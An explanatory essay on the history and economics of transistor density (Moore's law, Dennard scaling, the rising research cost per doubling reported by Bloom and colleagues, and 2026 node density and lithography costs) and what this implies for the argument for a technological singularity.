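# Transistor density, the rising cost of research, and the argument for a technological singularity

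## Transistor density, research effort and the singularity argument

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, held roughly true for half a century. Chips improved at this steady rate only because the industry kept expanding its research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling chip density came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which AI systems able to improve their own design quickly become far more intelligent than people. Sceptics argue that progress which needs ever more people and money just to keep its pace is unlikely to accelerate into a singularity. Proponents reply that this conclusion no longer follows once machines do the research.

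### Why smaller transistors made computing cheaper

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. In the kind that chipmakers have used for decades, current runs along a short channel of silicon between two contacts. A metal electrode, the gate, sits above the channel on a thin layer of insulator, and the voltage on the gate turns the current on or off. A few transistors wired together can do a simple logical operation, such as giving an output only when both inputs are on, and a processor is made of many such circuits.

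Chipmakers print the pattern for a whole layer of a chip at once by shining light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the silicon. The cost of a chip therefore depends mostly on the silicon, the processing and the package, and little on the number of transistors. If each transistor takes up half the area, the same piece of silicon holds twice as many, and each costs about half as much, provided the finer pattern is not much more expensive to print.

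In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at the early chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, described how the cost per component depends on the number of components on a chip. Adding components to a simple circuit cuts the cost of each one almost in proportion, since the silicon and the package stay the same. Past some point, defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In any given year, therefore, a certain number of components per chip minimizes the cost of each one. Moore put this number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much to make.

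The number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component had been doubling roughly every year. Moore saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years, so he projected 65,000 components per chip by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he had drawn a line through only five data points from 1959 to 1964.

The trend roughly held for another ten years, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth into its sources to judge whether it would continue. Sixteen yearly doublings since 1959 had multiplied the number of components on a chip by about 65,000. Larger chips accounted for a factor of roughly 20 and finer lines for roughly 32. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", which mostly meant wasting less silicon on the isolation and wiring between components. But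 by 1975 the best designs already packed components about as tightly as was practical, and Moore doubted that cleverness could contribute more than another factor of four. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade, and this revised figure is what people now mean by Moore's law.

### Density, count, speed and price

People use "Moore's law" for several quantities that moved together for a long time but later diverged. Transistor density is the number of transistors per unit of chip area. The number of transistors per chip is density multiplied by area, so it can rise without transistors shrinking if chips get bigger. In Moore's breakdown, density had risen about 3,200-fold by 1975 and chip area 20-fold.

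For the count, Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives 3,500 transistors in the best circuits of 1972 and 114 billion in those of 2022. That is 25 doublings in 50 years, almost exactly one every two years. Density has done less well lately. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* plots the smallest area that a transistor could occupy in each generation of manufacturing technology and finds that density doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002, with the pace easing a little after that and levelling off markedly since 2020. (The industry's name for such a generation is a process node. The labels, "5 nm" or "2 nm", once tracked the length of a transistor's gate and no longer measure any feature of the chip.)

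For about three decades, transistors also got faster as they got smaller. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) explained why this was possible in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. They proposed dividing every dimension of the transistor and its voltage by the same factor, and multiplying the concentration of the impurities that make silicon conduct by that factor. With a factor of five, each transistor occupies a twenty-fifth of the area, switches five times as fast and draws a twenty-fifth of the power. Twenty-five of them therefore fit in the space of one original transistor and together give off the same heat as it did. The group built transistors at the original and reduced sizes and found that the measured curves of current against voltage nearly coincided after rescaling by five.

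The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) explains that without Dennard scaling, a chipmaker who kept adding transistors would eventually have generated enough heat to melt the chip. Dennard and his co-workers found that one quantity, the change in gate voltage needed to shut a transistor off properly, did not shrink with the rest.

Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage, according to the chip company Rambus. Transistors continued to shrink and chips continued to gain more of them, but running the transistors faster now produced more heat than the chip could shed.

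Buyers care about price-performance, the number of computing operations they get per dollar of hardware. It depends on density, speed, chip design and the seller's price. Performance and transistor count have grown at somewhat different rates. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* reports that the computing capacity of personal computers doubled every 1.5 years between 1975 and 2009, while the number of transistors doubled every two years. The gap can be much wider. Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI work, owed only a fraction of its gain over earlier generations to smaller transistors, according to Soft Machines, and much of the rest to more efficient ways of representing numbers and doing arithmetic on them. A slowdown in density therefore need not slow price-performance equally, and the 18-fold rise in research that Bloom and his co-authors report concerns density rather than price-performance.

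### Exponential growth and faster growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year, so its doubling time is fixed. Growth is faster than exponential when the percentage keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) repeats an example of the second kind that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, published in 1996. In the example, AI systems as capable as people design processors, and doubling a processor's speed takes them two years. Once they run on the faster processors, they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The table compares this with a doubling time that stays at two years.

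| Doubling | Fixed doubling time | Total time | Shrinking doubling time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2 years | 4 years | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3rd | 2 years | 6 years | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 4th | 2 years | 8 years | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| 5th | 2 years | 10 years | 1.5 months | 3.88 years |
| 10th | 2 years | 20 years | about 1.4 days | just under 4 years |

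The last column never exceeds four years, no matter how many rows are added, because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 4. In theory, the speed becomes infinite at that date. Chalmers grants that physics would cut the process short, but thinks it might first carry machines far beyond human ability. The example also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, which was not true for transistor density.

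Growth that would reach infinity at a finite date is called hyperbolic, and it is the usual model of a singularity. Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of the idea, quotes figures from a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. If intelligence instead doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. A period of hyperbolic growth can also end. Thorstad's example is world population, for which a well-known 1960 model implied an infinite number of people by 2026 if the trend continued. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

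### Good's argument and the singularity hypothesis

The argument for a singularity goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, making the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He expected that machine before 2000. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" in 1983.

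Good's argument implies that machine intelligence would keep increasing, but not how fast. Suppose each generation of machines takes two years to design a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent (assuming intelligence can be measured on such a scale). Intelligence then doubles about every fourteen and a half years. That would be extraordinary, but it is exponential growth at a constant rate. For the growth rate to rise, the generations have to get shorter or the percentage gains larger.

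Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion" like the one in the table, and points out that either could happen without the other. He concludes that, absent some disaster or a decision to stop, superintelligence will follow human-level AI "soon after", which he stipulates to mean within decades. Thorstad formulates the singularity hypothesis as a stronger claim, that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, through growth that keeps accelerating until it causes a discontinuity in human history.

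AI could improve quickly for a long time, and could overtake people, without the singularity hypothesis being true. The hypothesis requires self-sustaining acceleration, in which the rate of growth keeps rising without more people, money or chips from outside. An industry that doubles its budget every year may progress just as fast for a while, but its progress slows when its budget growth slows.

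### The argument from finite resources

Moore's law first came into this debate on the side of the proponents. Yudkowsky's essay of 1996 extrapolated hardware trends to a singularity by 2021 (he later disowned both the date and the method), and Soft Machines observes that many people now use "Moore's law" as shorthand for the belief that technology in general accelerates. Thorstad reads the same record the other way. Reduced to its steps, the sceptical argument from resources runs like this:

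1. For about half a century, transistor density grew exponentially.
2. The research effort behind it also grew exponentially, because each doubling took more research than the last.
3. People, money, energy and materials are finite, so research effort cannot go on growing in this way.
4. Therefore a runaway acceleration toward superintelligence is implausible.

Research effort here means research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. The first two steps are linked by a decline in what each researcher adds to the growth rate, which Bloom and colleagues call falling research productivity. Growth stays exponential because there are many more researchers than before.

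By themselves, the three steps above predict only that chips will improve more slowly, so the conclusion needs two more premises. One is that AI research will meet the same falling returns as chip research. The other is that if exponentially growing effort produced a constant rate of growth, a rising rate would require effort that grows even faster, which would reach the limits of finite resources sooner.

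Proponents of a singularity dispute the argument at several points, including who does the research. The second step measures effort in human researchers, whose number grows slowly and who need wages. If AI systems can do the work, better chips provide more and faster researchers, so the progress itself supplies the extra effort.

An acceleration in AI may not need better chips. In 2010, Chalmers thought that software was the biggest bottleneck on the way to AI, and better algorithms can run on existing chips. Past growth in transistor density might then be of limited use in predicting how fast AI can improve, unless research on algorithms has the same falling returns.

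Resources for research are finite, but spending could grow for a long time before it reached a limit, and AI that made the whole economy larger would raise that limit. How much progress this spending could buy depends on what each further gain costs and whether the returns arrive soon enough to pay for the next one.

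## How much research each doubling of transistor density has taken

The standard estimate of how much research it has taken to increase transistor density comes from Bloom and three other economists. They tested a common assumption in models of economic growth, that a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a fixed percentage rate. Moore's law was the leading example in both their 2017 working paper and the final article, published in 2020. Semiconductors suit this test better than most industries do because transistors can be counted and listed companies publish what they spend on research.

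The method comes down to one division:

research productivity = growth rate of the technology ÷ research effort

If research productivity is constant, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, and a fixed number of researchers still produces exponential progress. Whether productivity has been constant depends on how one measures the growth rate and the number of researchers.

### Measuring the growth rate and the effort

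Bloom and colleagues assumed a constant growth rate of 35 per cent a year from 1971 onward. This is the continuously compounded rate for doubling every two years, equivalent to an increase of 41 per cent from one year to the next. They support it with a chart of the number of transistors per processor, which runs close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They knew of the reports that Moore's law was slowing, and argued that a slowdown would only strengthen their result, since it would mean even less growth from the same research. They call the quantity "chip density", although the chart shows transistors per chip.

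"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates research effort from the research and development (R&D) budgets of 30 chip companies from around the world, including Intel, Fairchild, Texas Instruments and Samsung, and of 11 companies that make equipment for chip factories. Much of the research at conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba had nothing to do with chips, so the paper counts each company's R&D budget in proportion to the share of its American patents in the class for semiconductor devices. If a fifth of a conglomerate's patents were in that class, a fifth of its R&D budget would be counted.

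They then divided the total by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree. If a company doubles the pay of the same hundred engineers, its R&D budget rises but it does no more research, and dividing by the wage removes the difference. This also partly adjusts for talent, because if an expanding industry has to hire less able people, they should earn less and so add less to the total. The result measures more than the number of researchers, since R&D budgets also pay for machines and materials.

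### Eighteen times the effort for the same growth

On this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If the effort of 1971 is one unit, each unit of effort yielded 35 percentage points of growth in 1971 (35 ÷ 1) and about 1.9 in 2014 (35 ÷ 18). Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, by an average of 6.8 per cent a year, which halves it about every ten years.

Taken literally, these numbers mean that a research force the size of 1971's, working on the chips of 2014, would have needed about 36 years for the next doubling instead of two. If research productivity had stayed at its 1971 level, the effort of 2014 would have doubled the number of transistors about every 40 days. Both figures assume that growth stays proportional to effort over an enormous range, so neither is a forecast. But the second gives a sense of how much acceleration the fall in research productivity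 prevented.

Transistors per chip doubled 21 or 22 times in 43 years, which multiplied them by about three million. Research effort rose 18-fold, so on average each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. That rise looks modest compared with the gain in transistors, and the diminishing-returns parameter β (the percentage by which research productivity falls when the technology improves by one per cent) is low. Dividing the 6.8 per cent annual fall in research productivity by the 35 per cent annual growth in transistors per chip gives a β of about 0.2.

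Bloom and colleagues think the industry kept paying for research despite falling returns because demand for better chips, which nearly every other industry could use, grew so fast. They also note that people often treat the doubling of density as a target for research programmes. Companies that plan to a fixed schedule will spend whatever it requires, which would help to explain how growth stayed so steady while research effort rose so much.

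### Which research to include

The 18-fold figure depends on whose research counts toward Moore's law, and Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation with other choices. Their broad count includes the whole R&D budget of a specialist such as Intel and uses patent shares only for conglomerates. Their narrow count applies the patent share to every company. The 18-fold baseline appears to use the plain broad count, since their table lists the other combinations separately.

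| Research included | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Fall in research productivity per year | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 10.3 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 14.5 |
| Narrow, conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 12.3 |
| Broad, conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 9.1 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 5.1 |

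The narrow and broad counts differ mostly in how they treat companies like Intel. In 1970, 75 per cent of Intel's patents were in the semiconductor class, but by 2010 only 8 per cent were. If the rest of its research in 2010 went into circuit design, software and other things that do not make transistors smaller, the narrow count is the better one. But patents are a rough guide to research budgets. A new manufacturing process can cost a lot to develop and yield few patents, in which case the narrow count leaves out research it should include.

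The half weights also address the worry that some newer companies' semiconductor patents may have little to do with packing more transistors onto a processor. Micron and SK Hynix, for example, make memory chips, and others make chips for televisions and cars. Giving these companies and the conglomerates half weight makes the measured rise in research larger, which can only happen if together they did a bigger share of the research in 1971 than in 2014. Research with other aims did grow, but removing some of it in this way does not shrink the measured rise.

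The 347-fold rise in Intel's research overstates how much more research Moore's law has come to require. In 1971 Intel was a small newcomer that did 0.4 per cent of the industry's research, by the paper's estimate. Most of the increase reflects its growth into one of the largest chipmakers in the world. In the narrow count, the whole industry's research rose 8-fold, so Intel's share of it rose roughly 43-fold. Only the 8-fold rise has anything to do with chips getting harder to improve. Adding AMD, Intel's rival in processors, raises the 347-fold figure only to 352-fold, because AMD was also small in 1971.

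The choice of wage matters too, though less. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less exceptional, and graduate income would then rise more slowly than the pay of a researcher of constant ability. Dividing research spending by graduate income would therefore exaggerate the growth in effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues tried two substitutes in their *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019). Adding one percentage point a year to graduate wage growth reduces the annual fall in research productivity from 6.8 to 5.8 per cent. Using economic output per person instead reduces it to 5.6 per cent. Over 43 years, these rates correspond to a 12-fold and an 11-fold rise in effort.

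### Density grew in bursts

The assumption of constant growth looks like the weakest part of the calculation, and a closer study of density shows that growth was not strictly constant. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) divides the number of transistors by the area of the chip for the densest product in each year from 1959 to 2013, using Fairchild's chips for the early years and Intel's after that. The series ends in 2013 because Intel stopped publishing transistor counts and chip sizes in 2014.

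The number of transistors per chip doubled every 14 months at first and every 25 months later, as Moore's law would suggest. But the area of the chips also doubled about every eight years, so density doubled more slowly, every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months afterwards. Doubling every 33 months means growth of about 25 per cent a year, well below the 35 per cent that Bloom and his co-authors assumed.

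The growth was also uneven. Burg and Ausubel describe six waves, each with a roughly tenfold rise in density over about six years, followed by at least three years of little change. They suggest that the pauses occur because companies need time to sell products made with an established technology before they pay for the next one. They compared different descriptions of the growth using a statistical score that falls as the fit improves and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. Exponential growth with a single change of rate scored −26, two S-shaped curves −40 and six S-shaped curves −46.

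The evidence that density grew unevenly looks stronger than the evidence that it followed exactly six S-curves. Six S-curves have 18 adjustable parameters, and the series has at most 55 points, one per year. For most of the period, the series also covers only Intel, so a flat stretch may reflect the company's product plans as much as any pause in engineering progress.

The 18-fold fall is the same with a growth rate of 25 per cent instead of 35 per cent, since the division becomes 25 ÷ 1 in 1971 and 25 ÷ 18 in 2014. But the research needed rises more from one doubling to the next, because density doubles less often than the transistor count. With research effort growing at the baseline rate, each doubling of density took about 21 per cent more research than the one before, compared with 14 per cent more for each doubling of the count.

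Because density rose in waves, measured research productivity (density growth divided by research effort) is near zero in a flat year and very high a year or two later. Figures for single years therefore mean little, and only averages over a decade or more are informative. Each wave was a tenfold gain in density, and waves lasted about nine years on average. Research effort grew by over 80 per cent in nine years, so each tenfold gain took nearly twice the effort of the previous one.

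A lasting change in the growth rate would matter more. Burg and Ausubel found that every point since 1999 lies above the line for steady doubling every 33 months, which suggests that density grew faster in later decades. If growth had been 50% faster at the end of the period than at the start, research productivity would have fallen 12-fold rather than 18-fold. They also report that transistors have shrunk much more slowly since 2000, which would make the fall in productivity larger. Neither correction comes close to offsetting the rise in research effort.

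Another check does not assume constant growth. Economists measure an industry's total factor productivity, which is its output relative to all the labour, equipment and materials it uses, and an existing database gives this for American semiconductor manufacturing. Bloom and colleagues replaced the 35 per cent with the growth of this measure and compared it with research done five years earlier, since new ideas take time to reach the factory. With the two substitute wages, research productivity fell by 4.6 and 4.4 per cent a year between 1975 and 2011, against 5.8 and 5.6 per cent for Moore's law. The decline is somewhat slower on this measure, which does not rely on transistor counts, but research productivity still halved about every 15 years.

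### Missed research, borrowed ideas and duplicated work

If the data leave out a larger share of the research from the early years than from the later ones, they exaggerate the rise in effort. Bloom and colleagues regard this as a real danger, so they included companies that have since faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. As the Intel example shows, counting only today's famous companies would miss nearly all the research done in 1971. Still, the omissions would have to be very large to change the conclusion. If Bloom and colleagues had missed half of the research in 1971 and none in 2014, effort would still have risen 9-fold. For effort not to have risen at all, they would need to have missed about 94 per cent of the research in 1971.

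Chipmakers also use ideas from research they did not fund, such as work in another branch of materials science. Bloom and colleagues argue that this borrowing cannot explain the decline they found in research productivity, because outside ideas make the industry's research look more productive than it is. Their argument holds as long as the supply of outside ideas did not shrink. If chipmakers borrowed much less by 2014 than in the 1970s, some of the measured decline would come from the loss of outside ideas rather than a fall in the productivity of the industry's own research. Company budgets cannot settle this because they do not record ideas from outside.

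Two laboratories working on the same problem may find the same solution, so doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the number of new ideas. Economists represent this duplication by raising research effort to a power λ (lambda) below one. With λ at three quarters, an 18-fold rise in effort counts as only about a 9-fold rise in useful effort. With this value, Bloom and colleagues calculated that research productivity for Moore's law would have fallen by 5.1 per cent a year, halving every 14 years.

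They preferred to leave λ at one, partly because dividing by wages already accounts for hiring less able people, and because duplication should be worse when research doubles within a year than when it grows over decades. They add that economists disagree on the value, and that some have considered values above one because researchers also help each other. Whatever its value, λ only determines how much of the decline is attributed to the remaining improvements being harder to find, and how much to more people looking for the same ones. The companies had to pay for the 18-fold rise in research either way.

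### Counting doublings or counting transistors

The economist Brad DeLong (2017, *Must-Read*) objected to how an early draft framed the result, which was then still a 25-fold increase in researchers. By his count, transistor density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would therefore add 32 million times as many transistors to the same area as the first one had. He asked whether it was surprising that this takes 25 times as many researchers. He found it odd to treat exponential growth as normal and call anything less "harder".

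By DeLong's figures, each researcher was adding over a million times as many transistors to a given area as a researcher did in the early 1970s, so by that measure research productivity soared. Both descriptions are arithmetically correct and use the same facts, so the disagreement is over what counts as one unit of progress.

Bloom and colleagues define ideas as proportional improvements. One idea raises density by a certain percentage, whatever the current density, so a constant flow of ideas produces constant exponential growth. They call this "just a convenient definition" and say that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Their reasons for using the definition are that it is standard in research on economic growth, fits the patent statistics for most of the 20th century, and lets them compare computer chips with corn, since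 a percentage has no units.

The proportional measure is the relevant one for the singularity argument, because that argument depends on growth rates. DeLong's objection does limit what the word "harder" implies. Chip engineers were making larger absolute gains than ever, but it took 18 times the effort to keep those gains proportional to the density they had already reached. This does not imply that the engineers had become less capable or that the technology was running out of possible improvements.

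### Later challenges, and what caused the decline

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent challenge to Bloom and his co-authors. It separates two steps that they treat as one, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth. Because the second step can fail even when the first succeeds, the paper measures ideas directly, by counting patents. It links American patents to census records of all private US businesses with employees from 1977 to 2021.

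Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose over the period. A company that raised its R&D spending by 10 per cent could expect about 2.6 per cent more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8 per cent more by the mid-2010s. Fort and colleagues also found that companies whose stock of patents grew faster tended to increase their sales per worker faster, and that this link did not weaken. The growth that patents did not account for declined. They conclude that something other than a shortage of ideas is holding back growth, and mention market structure and regulation among the possible causes. Ando, Bessen and Wang defend a similar position in *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025).

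This is a serious objection to inferring a shortage of ideas from national growth figures, but it is much weaker against the semiconductor result, for two reasons. First, the main results of Fort and colleagues pool companies from all industries, and manufacturers' share of patenting fell from more than half in the 1970s to less than a third by the 2010s, so the later figures mostly describe other kinds of business. Second, among the listed companies whose accounts Bloom and his co-authors used, the unadjusted number of patents per dollar fell, although quality-adjusted measures rose.

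The other reason is that transistor density is a physical quantity. Regulation or a strong competitor can hold down a company's sales even when its engineers do good work, but neither has much effect on how many transistors fit in a square millimetre once a new process works. If chip engineers did file more patents per dollar in 2014 than in 1971, that would mean each doubling of density required many more patented ideas than before. A doubling would still have taken 18 times as much research, and the argument from finite resources is about that increase.

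Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity?* (2020), a blog post about the study, mentions that Moore's law may be a bad example because it runs into physical limits that other research does not face. The study's other results count against this. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields and for the American economy as a whole, and declined in more than 85 per cent of the companies they examined. But one of their two measures for cotton shows a slight improvement, and two measures for cancer research rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before they fell. Bloom and colleagues suggest, based on the cancer results, that ideas in some fields get easier to find before they get harder.

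The calculation cannot show why research productivity fell. The usual explanation is that engineers make the easier improvements first. Bloom and colleagues also cite evidence that inventors are older when they first patent and work in larger teams, as one would expect if people had to learn more before they could add anything new. They mention two other possibilities that do not depend on research getting harder. Governments may have cut back on the basic research that companies build on, and established companies may have turned to "defensive" R&D, which protects their market position without improving the product much. If chipmakers did a lot of defensive research, part of the 18-fold rise in research was not needed for the doublings.

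## What a further gain in density costs in 2026

Bloom and colleagues' figures end in 2014, and since then the gain in density from one process node to the next has become much smaller. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other companies, is the largest producer of advanced chips. TSMC (2024) claims that its 2 nm process, N2, has more than 1.15 times the chip density of its previous 3 nm process, N3E. Mass production began on N3E in late 2023 (Tom's Hardware, *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*) and on N2 in late 2025 (Hardwareluxx, *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*). At two years per step, doubling density would take about ten years, because it takes five gains of that size (1.15⁵ ≈ 2).

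### Density gains at TSMC, Samsung and Intel

The same calculation for the latest and next processes of all three leading companies gives these doubling times:

| Step | Stated gain in density | Years between the two | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, N3E to N2 | 1.15 times | 2 | 10 years |
| TSMC, N2 to A14 | 1.2 times | 3 | 11 years |
| Samsung, SF3 to SF2P | 1.14 times | 2 | 10 years |
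| Intel, Intel 3 to 18A | 1.3 times | about 1.5 | 4 years |
| Intel, 18A to 14A | 1.3 times | about 3 | 8 years |

For comparison, the number of transistors per chip historically doubled every two years, and Burg and Ausubel found that density doubled every 33 months.

TSMC plans to mass-produce A14 in 2028. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) gives the density gain as 1.2 times. TSMC has also given gains of 23 and 25 per cent for A14 on slightly different measures, which would shorten the doubling time to nine or ten years. A13, due a year after A14, takes up 6 per cent less area. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026) puts the total gain in logic density from the 2 nm generation to A13 at 30 per cent over nearly four years, which also means about ten years per doubling.

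Samsung's figure combines two small gains. Its first 2 nm process, SF2, reduces area by only 5 per cent compared with its second 3 nm process, according to TrendForce's (2025) report on Samsung's quarterly results. SF2P, the second 2 nm process, reduces area by another 8 per cent, according to TweakTown's *Samsung reportedly completes basic design of second-gen 2nm GAA process*. The first gain was so small partly because SF2 began as a 3 nm process. AnandTech's *Samsung Foundry Unveils Updated Roadmap* (2024) quotes a company spokesperson confirming that SF2 is a refined version of the process previously called SF3P.

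Intel appears to be increasing density faster, but it is catching up with TSMC. Intel (2026) gives 18A 1.3 times the density of Intel 3, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 14A performance and new 'Turbo Cells'* (2025) reports another 1.3 times for 14A. Intel planned to start trial production on 14A in 2027, so the table assumes mass production in 2028. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, an analysis for the research company TechInsights, estimates that TSMC's 2 nm logic is much denser than Intel's 18A. Intel also moved the wires that supply power to the back of the chip, which frees space on the front but can be done only once. TSMC plans the same change for A16 in 2027 and expects it to add only 7 to 10 per cent to density.

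The present slowdown might be another of the pauses that Burg and Ausubel found, but the announced processes make this less likely. If TSMC keeps to its plans, density will have grown slowly from late 2023 to 2029, about twice as long as the shortest of the earlier pauses.

### On-chip memory has shrunk less than logic

The "chip density" in TSMC's announcements is an average for a hypothetical chip that is 50 per cent logic, 30 per cent memory and 20 per cent analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals. These parts shrink at different rates. The memory is SRAM, a fast kind that is built into the processor and usually takes six transistors to store one bit.

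Hardwareluxx reports that SRAM density rose by 6 per cent from TSMC's 5 nm process to N3E and by 11 per cent from N3E to N2. The combined gain between 2020 and 2025 was 18 per cent, and at that rate density would take more than twenty years to double. Because logic shrinks faster than SRAM, memory takes up a growing share of the chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology*, the SRAM cell of Intel's 18A process covers 0.021 square micrometres, the same as on TSMC's 5 nm process.

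Sources disagree about how TSMC got the 11 per cent. Tom's Hardware reported in late 2024 that each memory cell would shrink from 0.021 to 0.0175 square micrometres. After TSMC had presented more details, Lapedus reported in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* that the cell was unchanged at 0.021 square micrometres. Comptoir Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026) gives the same size.

The later figure fits TSMC's other disclosures. A block of memory contains cells and the circuits that select and read them. Jones calculated that cells filled 67.5 per cent of the block at 7 nm. The same calculation gives 80 per cent for N2, using a cell of 0.021 square micrometres and a density of 38.1 megabits per square millimetre. TSMC therefore seems to have gained density mostly by shrinking the surrounding circuits, as Lapedus describes. This method will soon reach its limit, because cells already fill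 most of the block.

A14 may bring a real improvement in SRAM density. Hardwareluxx reports a gain of 28 per cent, and Comptoir Hardware, relaying a Korean report, says the cell will shrink by 19 per cent. If TSMC achieves this in 2028, SRAM density will have grown by half in eight years. Analog circuits apparently shrink least. If the shares of 50 per cent logic, 30 per cent memory and 20 per cent analog are measured by area, an average density gain of 1.2 times, with gains of 23 per cent in logic and 28 per cent in memory, implies a gain of only about 4 per cent in analog.

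### Lithography machines at $200 million and $400 million

The wavelength of the light limits how fine a pattern chipmakers can print. Through the 2010s they used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm, and they now use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nm for the finest layers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. The machines produce the light in a plasma of hot metal and focus it entirely with mirrors, as Soft Machines explains. A standard machine costs $200 million and the newest version, High-NA, costs $400 million, according to Reuters' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*.

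NA, or numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. Raising it from 0.33 to 0.55 lets the machine print features about 40 per cent smaller with the same light. Chipmakers can also get finer patterns from a standard machine by splitting a layer between two or more exposures, but each exposure adds processing steps. A High-NA machine at twice the price can pay for itself where one exposure replaces two, as long as it works about as fast as a standard machine.

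TSMC long doubted that High-NA lithography was worth the price. In April 2026 its deputy chief operating officer, Kevin Zhang, called it "very, very expensive", and Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC would not need it for any process through 2029. By September TSMC had committed to using it from 2030, according to Reuters, while Samsung and the memory maker SK Hynix plan to start in 2028.

Intel already sells processors that it makes partly with High-NA machines. According to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), Intel uses them for certain layers of some 18A chips. It can print the same layers on standard machines and get the same share of working chips, so these processors are no denser than the others. For now, Intel gets extra capacity and experience for its next process.

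ASML's monopoly also affects what density costs. ASML has tied the price of its new lithography machines to how many wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) they process per hour. *ASML looks to increase prices of its Low-NA EUV tools* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company now wants to charge for other advantages too, and that TSMC is reportedly unhappy. Such price rises make density more expensive even if the engineering has not become harder.

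### Factories, chip designs and the companies that dropped out

Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, who helped finance Intel, is the observation that the price of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Recent factories have cost much less than it predicts. Samsung announced in 2014 that it would spend about $15 billion on a plant in Pyeongtaek, South Korea. If prices had doubled every four years, a similar plant would have cost about $85 billion in 2024. That year TSMC put the cost of three factories in Arizona at more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each.

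The comparison is rough because Pyeongtaek mainly makes memory and a factory's price depends on its size. But the prediction is nearly four times the actual figure, and the rise from $15 billion to $22 billion corresponds to doubling every 18 years. Density gains have shrunk while factories have become more expensive, though prices have risen more slowly than Rock's law predicts.

Designing a chip has also become more expensive. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimated in the late 2010s that a complex new design cost about $50 million on a 28 nm process and about $540 million at 5 nm. Such estimates include software and assume a large design made mostly from scratch, so many companies pay far less. Still, a $540 million design adds $540 to the cost of each chip if the company sells a million, and $5.40 if it sells a hundred million. Only products with very large sales or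 very high prices can justify the move to a new process.

This helps explain why manufacturers now release so many small improvements. N2U, which TSMC plans for 2028, increases logic density by only 2 to 3 per cent over its current 2 nm process, but customers can keep most of their existing designs. Samsung is also extending its 2 nm family, and its 1.4 nm process is now reportedly due in 2029, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Expands 2nm Portfolio Ahead of 2029 SF1.4 Mass Production* (2026). More than half of the gain in speed and power from SF2 to SF2P came from adapting the circuit design and the manufacturing process to each other, the kind of cleverness that Moore had expected to run out first.

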